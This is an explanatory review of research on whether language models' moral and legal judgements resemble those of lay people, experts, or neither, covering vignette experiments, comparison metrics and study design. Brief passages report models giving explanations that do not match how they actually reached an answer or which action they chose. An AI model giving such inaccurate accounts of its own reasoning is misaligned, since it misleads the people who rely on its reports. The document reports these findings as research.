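# Whether language models' moral and legal judgements resemble those of lay people, experts or neither

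## The question and the three rival answers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, will answer moral and legal questions, such as whether a lie was wrong or whether a patient's consent was valid. Psychologists and philosophers have put questions of this kind to people for decades, so researchers can compare the models' answers with people's and see which people, if any, the models resemble.

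In one example, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company's board that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and wants the profit. The company starts the program, and the environment suffers. Did the chairman harm the environment intentionally? In a second version, the program will help the environment instead of harming it. The chairman is just as indifferent, the company goes ahead, and the environment benefits. Did he help it intentionally?

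Most people answer yes to the first question and no to the second, although the chairman cares equally little in both. Joshua Knobe's *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003) reports this result among 78 people in a Manhattan park, each of whom read only one version. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had brought it about intentionally, while 77% of those who read about the help said he had not. To check that the result did not depend on the corporate and pollution setting, Knobe wrote a second pair of stories in which a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill sends soldiers either into or out of the line of fire. The 42 people who read those stories split in much the same way (77% and 70%). Participants also assigned far more blame than praise, on average 4.8 against 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 6, and Knobe suggested that this might explain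 the difference in their judgements of intention. Large international teams have since replicated the chairman result.

The case has a clear lay answer but, in 2003 at least, had no single expert one. Philosophers were already arguing about whether anyone brings about a side effect intentionally. Alfred Mele had held that nobody ever does, and Michael Bratman that people sometimes do. Mele gave up his view in response to an early version of Knobe's paper.

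### Where a model's answer comes from

Knobe's study is a vignette experiment, in which participants judge a short story and the researcher varies one detail between versions. The average answer to one version is its condition mean. Because participants are randomly assigned to versions, a large gap between two condition means is probably due to the detail that changed. Researchers can run the same experiment on a language model with almost no changes. They paste in the story and the question, record the answer, and repeat this about a hundred times, since a model's output can vary from run to run.

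Two stages of training shape that output. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text by all sorts of authors, including judges and philosophers. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers users by training it on examples, ratings or written principles, and the ratings need not come from people. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a recent case in which the company wanted to make Claude less inclined to flatter users who ask about their relationships. The company had the model write two replies to each of a set of invented scenarios. A second copy of Claude, rather than a lay person or an ethicist, then graded the replies against the company's constitution, a document written by people on how Claude should behave.

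Some direct evidence suggests that post-training matters for the chairman pattern in particular. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) gave 80 stories of the same type, half with bad side effects and half with good ones, to three small open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They tested each model after pretraining and after further training, asking it to rate from 0 to 10 how intentional the side effect was. In the pretrained versions, the ratings for good and bad side effects largely overlapped, but after further training all three models rated the bad ones as more intentional. Copying the pretrained version's internal activity into one critical layer of the later version removed the difference. Pretrained models follow instructions poorly, which may explain part of the overlap, and these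 models were small even for 2025. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model's moral judgements come straight from its pretraining text.

### The three hypotheses

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (2023) sets out the competing positions. In it, Guilherme Almeida, José Luiz Nunes, Neele Engelmann, Alex Wiegmann and Marcelo de Araújo tested four models of the time (GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b) by repeating eight experiments from the research literature. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the work in 2024.

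The lay hypothesis is that models' moral and legal judgements match those of ordinary people in both direction and rough degree. A model that calls the chairman's harm intentional more often than his help matches people in direction. If it does so on every run, where people divide about four to one, it fails to match them in degree. Three of the four models showed this pattern.

The sui generis hypothesis (Latin for "of its own kind") is that models' judgements follow a pattern that no human group shows. Almeida and colleagues separated two forms of it: models might all depart from people in the same way, or each might depart in its own way. A shared departure would suggest a common cause. Almeida and colleagues suspected the models' architecture, although similar training text could presumably also produce it. Departures peculiar to one model would instead suggest that the cause lies in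 the choices of the company that trained it. If the departure is shared, a user who asks a second model for a second opinion gets the same skew. If each model has its own, studying one closely reveals rather little about the next, even the next one from the same company. Both forms could be true at once, even on the same question, and Almeida and colleagues reported signs of each.

Almeida and colleagues tested these two hypotheses against each other. They mentioned the third, that models' judgements are closest to those of experts, only in a footnote, where they called it "Expert AI". They speculated there that training may have taught models to tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. They did not test the idea because they doubted that moral expertise exists and, for many of the experiments, had no data from experts to compare with the models.

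The second reason was a good one in 2023, and the remedy is to collect the data. The first seems weaker. The expert hypothesis is a claim about resemblance, so it could be true even if moral philosophers are no wiser than lay people. It requires only that philosophers or judges answer in a recognisably different way from lay people, and that models answer as those experts do. It would stop being a separate position if experts answered just like everybody else, because then no result could favour it over the lay hypothesis.

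"Ordinary people" is also a loose label, which tends to mean whoever the original researchers could recruit. Knobe recruited people in a park. An experiment on rule-breaking that Almeida and colleagues repeated used 127 students from an introductory law course at an Irish university, and one could argue about whether they count as lay people or experts.

### The same answer by another route

A model could agree with people on every vignette and still reach its answers in a way that no person does. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from arithmetic. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path through the model estimates the sum while another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. If a user then asks how it got the answer, Claude instead describes the method taught in school, carrying the one.

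Almeida and colleagues drew this distinction between answers and underlying processes for moral and legal judgement. In their rule-breaking experiment, GPT-4's mean responses in each condition correlated closely with people's (0.92). But disapproval of what the character had done explained how the rule's moral purpose influenced people's verdicts, but not GPT-4's. They counted this difference as some support for the sui generis hypothesis, so on their usage a close match in answers is not quite enough to establish the lay hypothesis.

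Haas and colleagues named this difficulty the "facsimile problem" in a 2026 road-map for testing the moral competence of models. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains that nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer has the structure of the reasoning the answer seems to reflect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says more simply that it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on a road-map of this kind with researchers from Google DeepMind, told the UAB Reporter (2026) that moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, should be distinguished from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that matter morally. He does not think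 that current systems have moral competence.

Asking a model for its reasons does not solve the problem. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that explanations from 13 models overwhelmingly used the language of the two highest stages on a standard scale of moral development, regardless of model size or prompt wording. Most people do not talk like that. In some of the models, the stated justification did not match the chosen action. The researchers attribute these results to post-training, which they argue teaches the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally comes before it, though their evidence is correlational.

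Disagreement between a model and people is better evidence of how they reach their judgements than agreement is. If both read the same story and the model's answers differ systematically from people's, then the model must reach its answers by a different process.

### What hangs on the answer

The proposal that psychologists could survey language models instead of people depends on the lay hypothesis. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), which argues against the proposal, traces much of its appeal to a 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues. They found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and human ratings. Almeida and colleagues judged the more ambitious versions of the proposal "clearly off the mark, at least right now". The expert hypothesis would not support the proposal, because a survey of the public needs the public's answers.

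People already ask language models for advice. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and found that roughly 6% were requests for personal guidance, on matters that included law, parenting and ethics. According to the UAB Reporter, recent studies have found that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of other people, including the *New York Times* ethics columnist. People who take such advice may want to know whether it resembles what lay people would say, what experts such as lawyers would say, or neither.

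Courts also have an interest in the question. In *Judges On AI*, Alan Albright, a federal judge in Texas, considers how AI could organise material when judges prepare for hearings or draft opinions. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, want the judiciary to run its own secure site for testing the leading models because they find judges' current options unsatisfactory. Psychologists have also begun to assess models in the jury's role, as in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Jurors* (2025). The two roles call for different kinds of resemblance, because jurors, unlike judges, sit in court as ordinary members of the public.

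A further question is whether matching ordinary judgement is a good aim. Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million moral judgements, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States, shows how easily a description of people's moral views can be treated as a guide to what is right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that critics objected to the narrow sample, particularly because the developers presented Delphi as a future source of moral judgement and not merely as a summary of what those workers thought.

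Almeida and colleagues went further and argued that departing from human judgement could be an improvement. If two friends drive home equally drunk and one hits a pedestrian, people tend to judge that driver more harshly, partly because knowing the outcome makes them think the accident was more likely all along. Many philosophers regard this as a bias, and most of the models showed it more strongly than people do. If developers gradually reduced it, the models' answers would at first move closer to people's. If it really is a bias, the developers should keep reducing it, and the answers would then move apart again. Almeida and colleagues acknowledged that some would still want models to match people, out of respect for democratic ideals.

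The argument requires people to agree on what counts as a bias, and often they don't. Many philosophers and psychologists think that people who call the chairman's harm intentional and his help unintentional are letting their disapproval distort a factual question. Knobe has argued that the pattern is not a bias, and that moral considerations are part of how people ordinarily understand intention. Whether a model should share the pattern depends on who is right, and comparing its answers with anyone else's will not settle that.

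## What evidence would tell the three answers apart

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that evaluations of language models' moral judgement focus mainly on whether models can match human judgements of curated scenarios. But a model may rank cases in the same order as people do while judging them far more harshly, or give the average person's answer without showing any of the disagreement among people. And where lay people and experts agree, a model that closely matches one group also closely matches the other.

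### What each measure captures

The most common measure is the correlation between condition means. For each case i, let h<sub>i</sub> be people's average answer and m<sub>i</sub> the model's, and let H and M be the averages of those numbers over all the cases. The correlation is

r = Σ(m<sub>i</sub> − M)(h<sub>i</sub> − H) / √[Σ(m<sub>i</sub> − M)² × Σ(h<sub>i</sub> − H)²]

The correlation equals 1 when the model's answers rise and fall in exact proportion to people's, and −1 when they move in exactly the opposite way. The formula subtracts each side's average and divides by each side's variation, so the result doesn't depend on how harsh the model is overall or how widely its answers vary. Suppose people's mean answers on four cases are 3, 3.5, 4.5 and 5, and a model's are 2, 3, 5 and 6. The differences between the model's answers are twice as large as those between people's, but the correlation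 is still exactly 1.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but were clearly different in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse, and good or neutral ones as better, than people did.

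A correlation is also weaker evidence when it rests on few cases. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models' judgements with those of people who read about a doctor whose colleague is defrauding a health insurer. In the four versions of the story, the doctor keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models' ratings of the doctor's moral character correlated with those of one sample of people at 0.90 to 0.95. But each correlation was calculated from only four averages, one for each version, and two unrelated sets of four numbers will correlate at 0.90 or more about one time in twenty. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.92 even though it rated the silent doctor and the one who went to the newspaper almost identically (4.09 and 4.08 out of 6).

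Mean absolute distance is the obvious supplement:

D = (1/n) × Σ|m<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>i</sub>|

This is the average gap between the model's answer and people's over n cases, in points on the scale. For the model that doubles every difference, D is 0.75, so D detects the exaggeration. But a model can keep D fairly low by always answering near the middle of the scale. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave models 144 stories about who or what caused an outcome, and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story from people. GPT3.5-davinci-v3 reached the same verdict as people ("yes", "no" or "ambiguous") on 41% of the stories, against 32% for the small open model Alpaca-7B. Alpaca nevertheless had the smaller mean absolute error, 0.28 against 0.41, presumably because its answers stayed near the middle of the scale. It was no better than chance at separating the stories people said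 yes to from those they said no to.

Experimenters usually care less about single answers than about effects, meaning whether changing a detail changes the answer. A model can reproduce the effect of each detail separately and miss an interaction, where the effect of one detail depends on another. In media research, *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) reports that models reproduced 76% of published main effects but only 27% of interactions. Interactions also replicate less well with human participants, so the drop is not entirely due to the models. They are still a harder test, since a model is less likely to get one right by applying a general rule such as "harm is bad". In most of their experiments, Almeida and colleagues also pooled the human and model answers and tested whether the experimental change affected the two differently. It almost always did, even where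 the correlations were high.

Comparing effect sizes also requires care, because psychologists often report them as Cohen's d, the difference between two condition means divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of answers around the mean). If a bad outcome raises blame by one point in both people and a model, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for people and 0.3 for the model, then d is about 0.7 for people and 3.3 for the model. When Almeida and colleagues repeated an experiment on hindsight bias, the largest human effect was 0.83, while the models' significant effects ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. The narrow spread of the models' answers partly explains that gap.

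Differences in raw scale points avoid the problem. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated an experiment in which people judge someone more negligent for skipping a precaution that 90% of others take than for skipping one that 10% take. On a 21-point scale, the gap was 4.98 points among people and 9.71 points on average among models of 2025, so those models did react about twice as strongly. Arbel counts a model as aligned with people if its answers shift in the same direction as theirs, and the result meets that standard. The lay hypothesis also requires shifts of roughly the same size, which the result does not show.

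The spread of answers is worth reporting separately. In one scenario from *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, a person can hand an employee over to smugglers to save the other employees. About 30% of human participants called this highly immoral (1 on a 7-point scale), while 33% rated it above the midpoint. ChatGPT always answered 2 and Claude Sonnet always answered 3. Almeida and colleagues use the term "correct-answer effect", taken from earlier work on GPT-3, for cases where a model gives nearly the same answer on every run to a question that divides people.

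These measures involve experts only if the researcher has expert data. The researcher can then compute the model's distance from the lay mean and the expert mean and see which is smaller. Arbel did this with a story that lay people and legally trained respondents had already judged, about a customer charged a $2.99 fee that appeared only in the fine print. Five of eight models were nearer to the lay people, and three (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium) were nearer to the legally trained respondents. If each model were equally likely to be nearer to either group, five or more would be nearer to the lay people more than a third of the time. The prompts had also told the models to play ordinary members of the public, which if anything should have moved them closer to the lay people.

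### A worked example with fourteen cases

Suppose lay people and experts rate fourteen cases from 1 (fine) to 7 (very wrong). The two groups have the same mean rating on twelve cases, with means of 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 each occurring twice. The groups are known to differ on the other two, which are the diagnostic cases. Lay people give the first a mean of 5 and the second a mean of 3, and experts do the reverse.

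Now take a model that copies the experts perfectly. How well does it correlate with lay people? Both sets of ratings average 4. On the twelve shared cases the deviations from 4 are −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, each twice, and their squares add up to 56. Each diagnostic case adds 1 to the sum of squares on both sides, which makes 58. In the numerator the shared cases again contribute 56, but each diagnostic case contributes −1, because one group is above the average where the other is below it. So

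r = 54 / √(58 × 58) = 54/58 ≈ 0.93

A researcher with only lay data would probably report that the model judges much as ordinary people do. The mean absolute distance would not reveal a problem either, because it is only 0.29 points. The model is 2 points away from lay people on two cases and matches them on the other twelve.

The problem is worse if a second model agrees with lay people on both diagnostic cases but is slightly off elsewhere. Suppose it rates one of the two cases at each of the shared values 2, 3, 5 and 6 a point too high and the other a point too low. Its correlation with lay people is then 0.94, compared with 0.93 for the first model. Hardly anyone would consider that difference important, yet the two models fall on opposite sides of every question that divides the groups.

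A third model might answer 4 on both diagnostic cases and give the same answers as everyone else on the rest. Its answers would correlate at 0.98 with those of both lay people and experts. That is a closer match to lay people than either of the other models achieves, even though its answers on the diagnostic cases favour neither group.

Adding more shared cases makes all this worse, since each one pushes the correlations up without bearing on the question. Only the diagnostic cases separate the lay and expert hypotheses, and they have to be analysed by themselves. Correlation is no use with just two of them, because any two points lie on a straight line and the answer is always 1 or −1 (if it exists at all). A simpler score is the model's position between the groups. If the lay mean on a case is l, the expert mean is e and the model's mean is m, then

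p = (m − l) / (e − l)

is 0 when the model gives the lay answer, 1 when it gives the expert answer and 0.5 when it lands halfway. A score below 0 or above 1 means that the model lies outside the range between the two groups. The score becomes unstable when l and e are close together, so it suits only cases on which the groups are well apart.

### What each hypothesis predicts

| Evidence | Lay hypothesis | Expert hypothesis | Sui generis hypothesis |
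|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic cases | The lay answer (p near 0) | The expert answer (p near 1) | Outside both groups, or scattered from case to case |
| Biases that experts share with lay people | Present, about as strong as in lay people | Present, about as strong as in experts | Missing, reversed or much stronger |
| Spread of answers | Wide where lay people divide | Wide where experts divide | Unrelated to how far either group divides |
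| Reworded or new cases | Answers change when lay people's do | Answers change when experts' do | Answers follow the wording, or change as neither group's do |

In the row on shared biases, a model's lack of a bias is evidence that it resembles experts only if experts also lack that bias. If judges turn out to be as prone to hindsight bias as lay people, a model with the bias fits both the lay and the expert hypotheses. A model without it then fits neither, which counts towards the sui generis hypothesis.

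Spread is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence because the human figure measures disagreement between people, while the model's figure measures how much one system's answers vary when it is asked again. A single person asked the same question a hundred times would presumably repeat herself too. A narrow spread is therefore a problem for using the model to stand in for a population, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model resembles a typical lay person. It would be more useful to test whether the model's answers vary on the cases that divide people and stay steady on the cases that don't.

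Rewording helps because changing a few words can change the meaning of a case. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reports that people's ratings of the original and altered versions of 30 moral scenarios correlated at 0.54, while GPT-4o-mini's correlated at 0.99. If a model judges like lay people or experts, its ratings should change when that group's do. Such a test can help show which of the two groups a model resembles only if experts also rate the altered versions.

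Testing for any difference also unfairly favours the sui generis hypothesis, because with enough data any model will differ detectably from any group, as will one group of people from another. Wu and Dreher had two human samples, recruited in different ways and given slightly different wordings, which differed by 0.34 points out of 6 in how far they thought the doctor acted from duty. A model that missed one of the samples by that much would hardly count as unlike people. A sensible yardstick for "unlike any human group" is therefore how far apart two samples from the same group are. The five models typically missed the human condition means by much more than that, 1.1 to 1.4 points.

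### What can distort the comparison

The classic vignettes, and papers reporting what people said about them, are probably in the training data, so a model could give the lay answer by reproducing the published result. It could give the expert answer the same way, since textbooks and court judgments contain the expert answers to standard problems. Almeida and colleagues accepted that this objection applied to their two oldest and best-known experiments. They also pointed out that GPT-4's answers were close to people's on a deception experiment that was still in manuscript, so memorisation doesn't seem to be necessary for a match.

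Arbel addresses the problem by ignoring absolute ratings and comparing sessions given different versions of a story. Each session starts afresh, so the model cannot adjust its answers to look consistent across versions, or infer from the contrast what the researcher hopes to find. This deals well with cues in the prompt but less convincingly with memorisation, because Arbel closely followed three studies that law reviews had published by 2021. A model that had learned the finding "common practice matters more than cost" could apply it to either version without seeing the other.

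Almeida and colleagues told their models to reply with a number and not to explain their reasoning, whereas people filling in the same scale can think for as long as they like first. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and forbidding this may change the verdict. A scale's upper limit can also hide a model's sensitivity to details. In Wu and Dreher's study, between 45% and 71% of each model's responses gave the top rating to all three statements about the doctor's sense of duty. If a model already gives the top rating to one version of a story, changing a detail can't raise the rating, so the model will seem insensitive to that detail even if it isn't.

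In the deception experiment, Almeida and colleagues could use none of Llama 2's answers, and 73% of Claude 2.1's were in the wrong format. In the experiment on consent, Claude 2.1 gave no valid answer to any of the stories about sex. These losses are not random, and if a model declines the most sensitive cases, its average covers milder stories than the human average does. Researchers who drop ambiguous replies also make the model look more decisive than it was.

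Temperature controls how randomly a language model draws its next word from the probabilities it has assigned. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model answers "yes" to the question about the chairman and the environment 80% of the time, roughly as people do. The same model would answer yes 94% of the time at 0.5 and 67% of the time at 2. Whether its share of yes answers matches people's therefore depends on the temperature the researcher picked, even though its training is the same. Almeida and colleagues chose their settings after a few trial runs, using 1.2 for GPT-4 (on a scale up to 2) and between 0.85 and 0.95 for the others (on scales up to 1), and they asked for later work to vary temperature systematically. These high settings should have widened the spread of answers, so it is more striking that three of the four models never varied in their verdicts on the chairman.

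Running a model many times can make a difference from humans statistically significant even when it is too small to matter. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the average of a hundred runs has a standard error of about 0.03 points, so a gap of 0.1 points from the human mean can be significant. Arbel treats independent sessions as distinct experimental subjects, but Wu and Dreher object that further responses from one model are repeated samples from one system, not additional independent respondents.

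Whether to count runs or models depends on the claim. Many runs of GPT-4o are the right evidence for how it answers a given prompt, but for a claim about language models in general, the sample size is the number of models. Arbel's test of the five-to-three split counted models and found no significant result. Even that count overstates the effective sample size, because models trained on similar text are not fully independent.

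Asking a model to answer as many different people may not make its judgements vary as theirs would. Wu and Dreher gave each run an age, a gender and a student status, and the ratings barely changed.

### A test that could separate them

A decisive test would give the same unpublished cases to lay people, experts and several models, with the predictions written down before anyone sees the models' answers. Arbel's fee study put the same three questions to lay people, lawyers and eight models, but it used a single published story. Lay people also gave higher ratings than the lawyers did on all three questions (for fairness the difference was not significant), so a model that gave low ratings in general would have looked like a lawyer. This is a real possibility, because in another of Arbel's experiments the models' answers indicated far less consent than people's did.

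The researchers would therefore need diagnostic cases, with experts harsher than lay people on half of them and more lenient on the other half. A model's general severity would then move its judgements towards the experts' on the first half and away from them on the second. To find such cases, the researchers could write a large number, pilot them on both groups and keep those with the widest gaps between the groups' judgements. They should then measure the gaps again with new participants, because some of the widest will have been due to chance.

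Researchers would also want cases on which lay people and experts agree, a few that trigger biases both groups share, and pairs that describe the same case in different words. They should keep all the cases offline until the test is over, and ideally hold some back afterwards, because later models could be trained on any that are published.

Comparing a model with only lay people and experts is probably not enough. Experts differ from the general public in education as well as in specialist training, so a model that resembles graduates in general would be mistaken for one that resembles experts. Adding a third group, educated people with no background in law or ethics, would reveal the mistake. Judges and moral philosophers should be separate expert groups, since a model could resemble one and not the other.

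A study should test models from several companies, record their exact versions, and give every model each case in a fresh session. It should test them with and without reasoning before they answer, and at more than one temperature. It should report refusals as a separate outcome.

There is a strong case for fixing the analysis beforehand. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reanalysed a well-known study that used a model in place of survey respondents, varying only how the model was set up. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns of results ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. With that much variation, a researcher could find support for almost any of the three answers without doing anything that looks improper. Wu and Dreher, whose own analyses were not preregistered, recommend preregistering prompts, using new or paraphrased scenarios, and testing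 in other languages.

The plan also has to say how small a difference counts as a match. Failing to find a significant difference between a model and lay people doesn't show that they match, since a small or noisy study will miss real differences. When Wu and Dreher compared two sets of a model's ratings, they chose 0.20 points on their six-point scale as the smallest difference of interest and tested whether the gap was reliably smaller than that. The same test could be used here to compare a model with each group, with the bound based on how much two samples of lay people differ.

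Some results would still be hard to interpret. A model might average around 0.5 on the diagnostic cases, halfway between the groups, either because it lands near the middle on each case or because it gives the lay answer on half and the expert answer on the other half. Researchers would have to look at the individual cases to tell which. A model might also take the lay side throughout but go further than lay people do. If the lay answer is 5, the expert answer is 3 and the model's answer is 6, then p is −0.5. This counts against the lay hypothesis, but someone who only wanted to know which side the public would take might reasonably call it a success. Researchers should therefore decide before they collect the data whether they are testing for direction alone or for degree as well.

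## Evidence that models judge as ordinary people do

The first argument for the lay hypothesis is based on how developers train language models. Pretraining text is full of people's opinions on who was to blame, who broke the rules and what somebody should have done. In post-training, developers have usually adjusted models to people's ratings of the models' answers. Almeida and colleagues thought that post-training should, if anything, make a model more human-like.

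Neither step guarantees ordinary judgement. Lawyers and academics wrote much of the text that exists on consent or negligence, and raters choose the answers they want to hear from an assistant, which may not be what they would say themselves. One early comparison suggests that training on ratings can make a model's moral judgements less like people's. Nie and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3.5 on causal stories and 62 moral dilemmas. OpenAI had trained the earlier version to follow written instructions and the later one on human ratings. The later version matched people's verdicts on the causal stories slightly more often (41% against 38%, well within the margin of error), but matched them less often on the moral dilemmas (20% against 32%).

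### Early support, and a harder test

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's, which made the lay hypothesis look strong. The researchers used 464 scenarios that people had already rated for five published papers, such as yelling at a server, stealing a parking space or saving a person from being hit by a car. The model (text-davinci-003) rated each scenario on a scale from very immoral to very moral, after being shown 16 others as examples. The researchers had doubted that a language model could match people's ratings, and they ran checks to make sure that it had not simply memorised the scenarios.

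The scenarios run from rescuing people to killing them, so a model can achieve much of the 0.95 correlation just by telling good deeds from bad ones. Dillion and colleagues suspected something similar, noting that moral judgements depend heavily on features that are easy to detect in a text, such as an intentional agent, some damage and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 matched people less well where intuitions compete. People condemned coaches who root for the opposing team but the model didn't, and it rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues called their finding "just one anecdote". Later researchers found that rewording such scenarios in ways that change people's ratings barely changes models' ratings.

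The version of GPT-3.5 that reached 0.95 matched people on only 20% of the dilemmas in the study by Nie and colleagues. Those dilemmas came from papers in which researchers varied a few words at a time to see what shifts people's judgement. As with the causal stories, the answer to whether an act was permissible could be "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" (when between 40% and 60% of people said yes), so a model choosing at random would match people about a third of the time. GPT-4, the best model in the study, matched people on 42% of the dilemmas and 43% of the causal stories.

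This scoring penalises a model that always answers with a firm yes or no, because people were split on 29 of the 62 dilemmas and any firm answer to those counts as wrong. But GPT-3.5 also did poorly on the clear cases. Given one dilemma where most people approved and one where most didn't, it favoured the first 61% of the time, when chance would give 50%. GPT-4 did so 74% of the time.

Nie and colleagues then measured how each detail of a story affected the answers by subtracting the share of yes answers in stories without the detail from the share in stories with it. People were more willing to accept a harmful act if the person acting also saved her own life, whereas GPT-4 tended to be more willing to accept acts that benefited only others. People also tend to find harm more acceptable as a side effect than as the means to a good end, but none of the models clearly showed that preference.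 GPT-4 and ChatGPT did share people's reluctance to approve of harm inflicted by physical force, such as a push.

### Eight experiments on four models

Almeida and colleagues ran each model 100 times in each of the eight experiments they repeated, except the one on consent, where they ran it 200 times. They tested GPT-4 (the March 2023 version), Gemini Pro 1.0, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat 70b, all of which newer models have since replaced. For seven of the experiments, they calculated the correlation between each model's average response in each condition and people's. The eighth, on the chairman and the environment, has only two conditions, too few for a meaningful correlation.

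| Experiment | What people and models judged | Averages compared | GPT-4 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Whether deceiving someone is forbidden, permissible or obligatory | 9 | 0.96 | 0.82 (Gemini Pro only) |
| Moral foundations | How much considerations such as loyalty matter to right and wrong | 15 | 0.82 | 0.57 to 0.86 |
| Rule violation | Whether someone broke a rule | 31 | 0.92 | 0.59 to 0.65 |
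| Hindsight, one outcome shown | Risk, blame and punishment | 12 | 0.84 | 0.44 (not significant) to 0.75 |
| Hindsight, both outcomes shown | Risk, blame and punishment | 12 | 0.96 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| Consent | Whether consent was valid | 9 | 0.58 (not significant) | None significant |
| Causation | Whether someone caused an outcome | 16 | 0.68 | −0.01 to 0.40 (none significant) |

GPT-4's correlations are high in five of the seven rows, and supporters of the lay hypothesis could reasonably cite them. The deception result is perhaps the most impressive. In one story, a dying woman asks a doctor about her son, who the doctor knows has been killed in an accident. In one version the doctor wants to hide this because he is too busy to comfort her, and in another because she has less than an hour to live and he wants her to die in peace. In a third version, the woman is recovering from a heart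 attack, her son has only broken his leg, and the shock of hearing about it would kill her. Most people judged the deception forbidden in the first version, permissible in the second and obligatory in the third. GPT-4 followed the same pattern across all three stories in the experiment. However, in six of the nine cases it gave the expected answer on every run, while between 10% and 40% of people had dissented.

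On the moral foundations questionnaire, Claude 2.1's answers correlated with people's at 0.85 but still differed significantly on 11 of the 15 questions, and GPT-4's differed significantly on 7. All four models gave less weight to loyalty than people did, and all but Llama 2 gave clearly less to purity. In the United States, liberals usually give these two values less weight than conservatives do. Yet GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 described themselves as politically moderate every time, and Gemini Pro nearly always did.

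In the rule-breaking experiment, the stories varied whether someone had violated a rule's wording, whether he had violated its intended goal, and whether that goal was morally good or bad. Violating a good goal raised people's ratings by about two points, while violating a bad one made no reliable difference. All four models also gave more weight to good goals than to bad ones. This was the only experiment in which the models' answers varied about as much as people's. But the people were the 127 Irish law students, whose introductory course might well have discussed the wording and purpose of rules, so GPT-4's 0.92 reflects agreement with a rather unusual group of lay people.

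The two hindsight experiments used the same stories. In the first, participants learned only one outcome, and a bad outcome affected the models' judgements more than people's (except for Gemini Pro, which gave few usable answers). In the second, each participant saw both a harmless and a bad outcome. This removes most of people's bias, presumably because they notice that the character took the same risk each time. In GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, the outcome no longer affected judgements of risk, recklessness or negligence. Its effect shrank in Claude 2.1 but remained large, while in Llama 2 most of the effects grew. So the four models behaved in at least three different ways, although each model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.82 or higher.

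### The chairman again

Cramér's V is a standard measure, from 0 to 1, of how strongly two yes-or-no variables are associated. The three models that called the chairman's harm intentional and his help unintentional on every run scored 1. Knobe's original figures give a value of about 0.59. Llama 2 scored 0.39, so its judgements depended less on whether the chairman harmed or helped than those of Knobe's participants did.

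Almeida and colleagues also asked how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 gave him more of both than people did. Claude 2.1 always gave him exactly 3 for helping the environment, and distinguished less between the help and harm versions than people did. Like people, all four models blamed him for the harm significantly more than they praised him for the help, but none matched people in how much blame and praise they gave.

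Knobe's result was probably also in the models' training data. The causation and consent experiments are more informative, because the models' judgements differed from people's even though the findings had already been published.

### A reversal that GPT-4 missed

People's judgements about what caused something depend partly on who broke a rule. In a story from the causation experiment, a boss tells Suzy to be in a room at nine o'clock and tells Billy to stay away. Both turn up, which triggers a motion detector that goes off whenever it detects more than one person. People agree more strongly that Billy set off the detector than they do in a version where the boss had allowed him to come.

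If one person is enough to set off the detector, Billy's disobedience has the opposite effect, and people see him as less of a cause when he wasn't supposed to be there than when he was.

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, who ran the original experiment, explained the reversal by arguing that when someone breaks a rule, people readily picture what would have happened if he had obeyed it. If Billy had obeyed, the first detector would not have gone off, so his presence seems to have made the difference. Suzy would have set off the second detector anyway, so Billy's presence seems not to matter. The experiment tested this explanation, and the reversal was the main evidence for it.

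All four models rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause when both people were needed, though the difference was not reliable for Claude 2.1. When one person was enough, people rated the rule-breaker as less of a cause, but GPT-4 and Gemini Pro still rated him as more of one (by 1.2 and 0.71 standard deviations). Moral judgement may affect these two models' causal ratings more than it affects people's, or the models may be less sensitive to how the two actions combine. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 rated him as less of a cause, as people did (−0.48 and −0.33). Neither effect was reliably different from zero, but for both models the effect of breaking the rule depended significantly on whether the detector needed one person or both.

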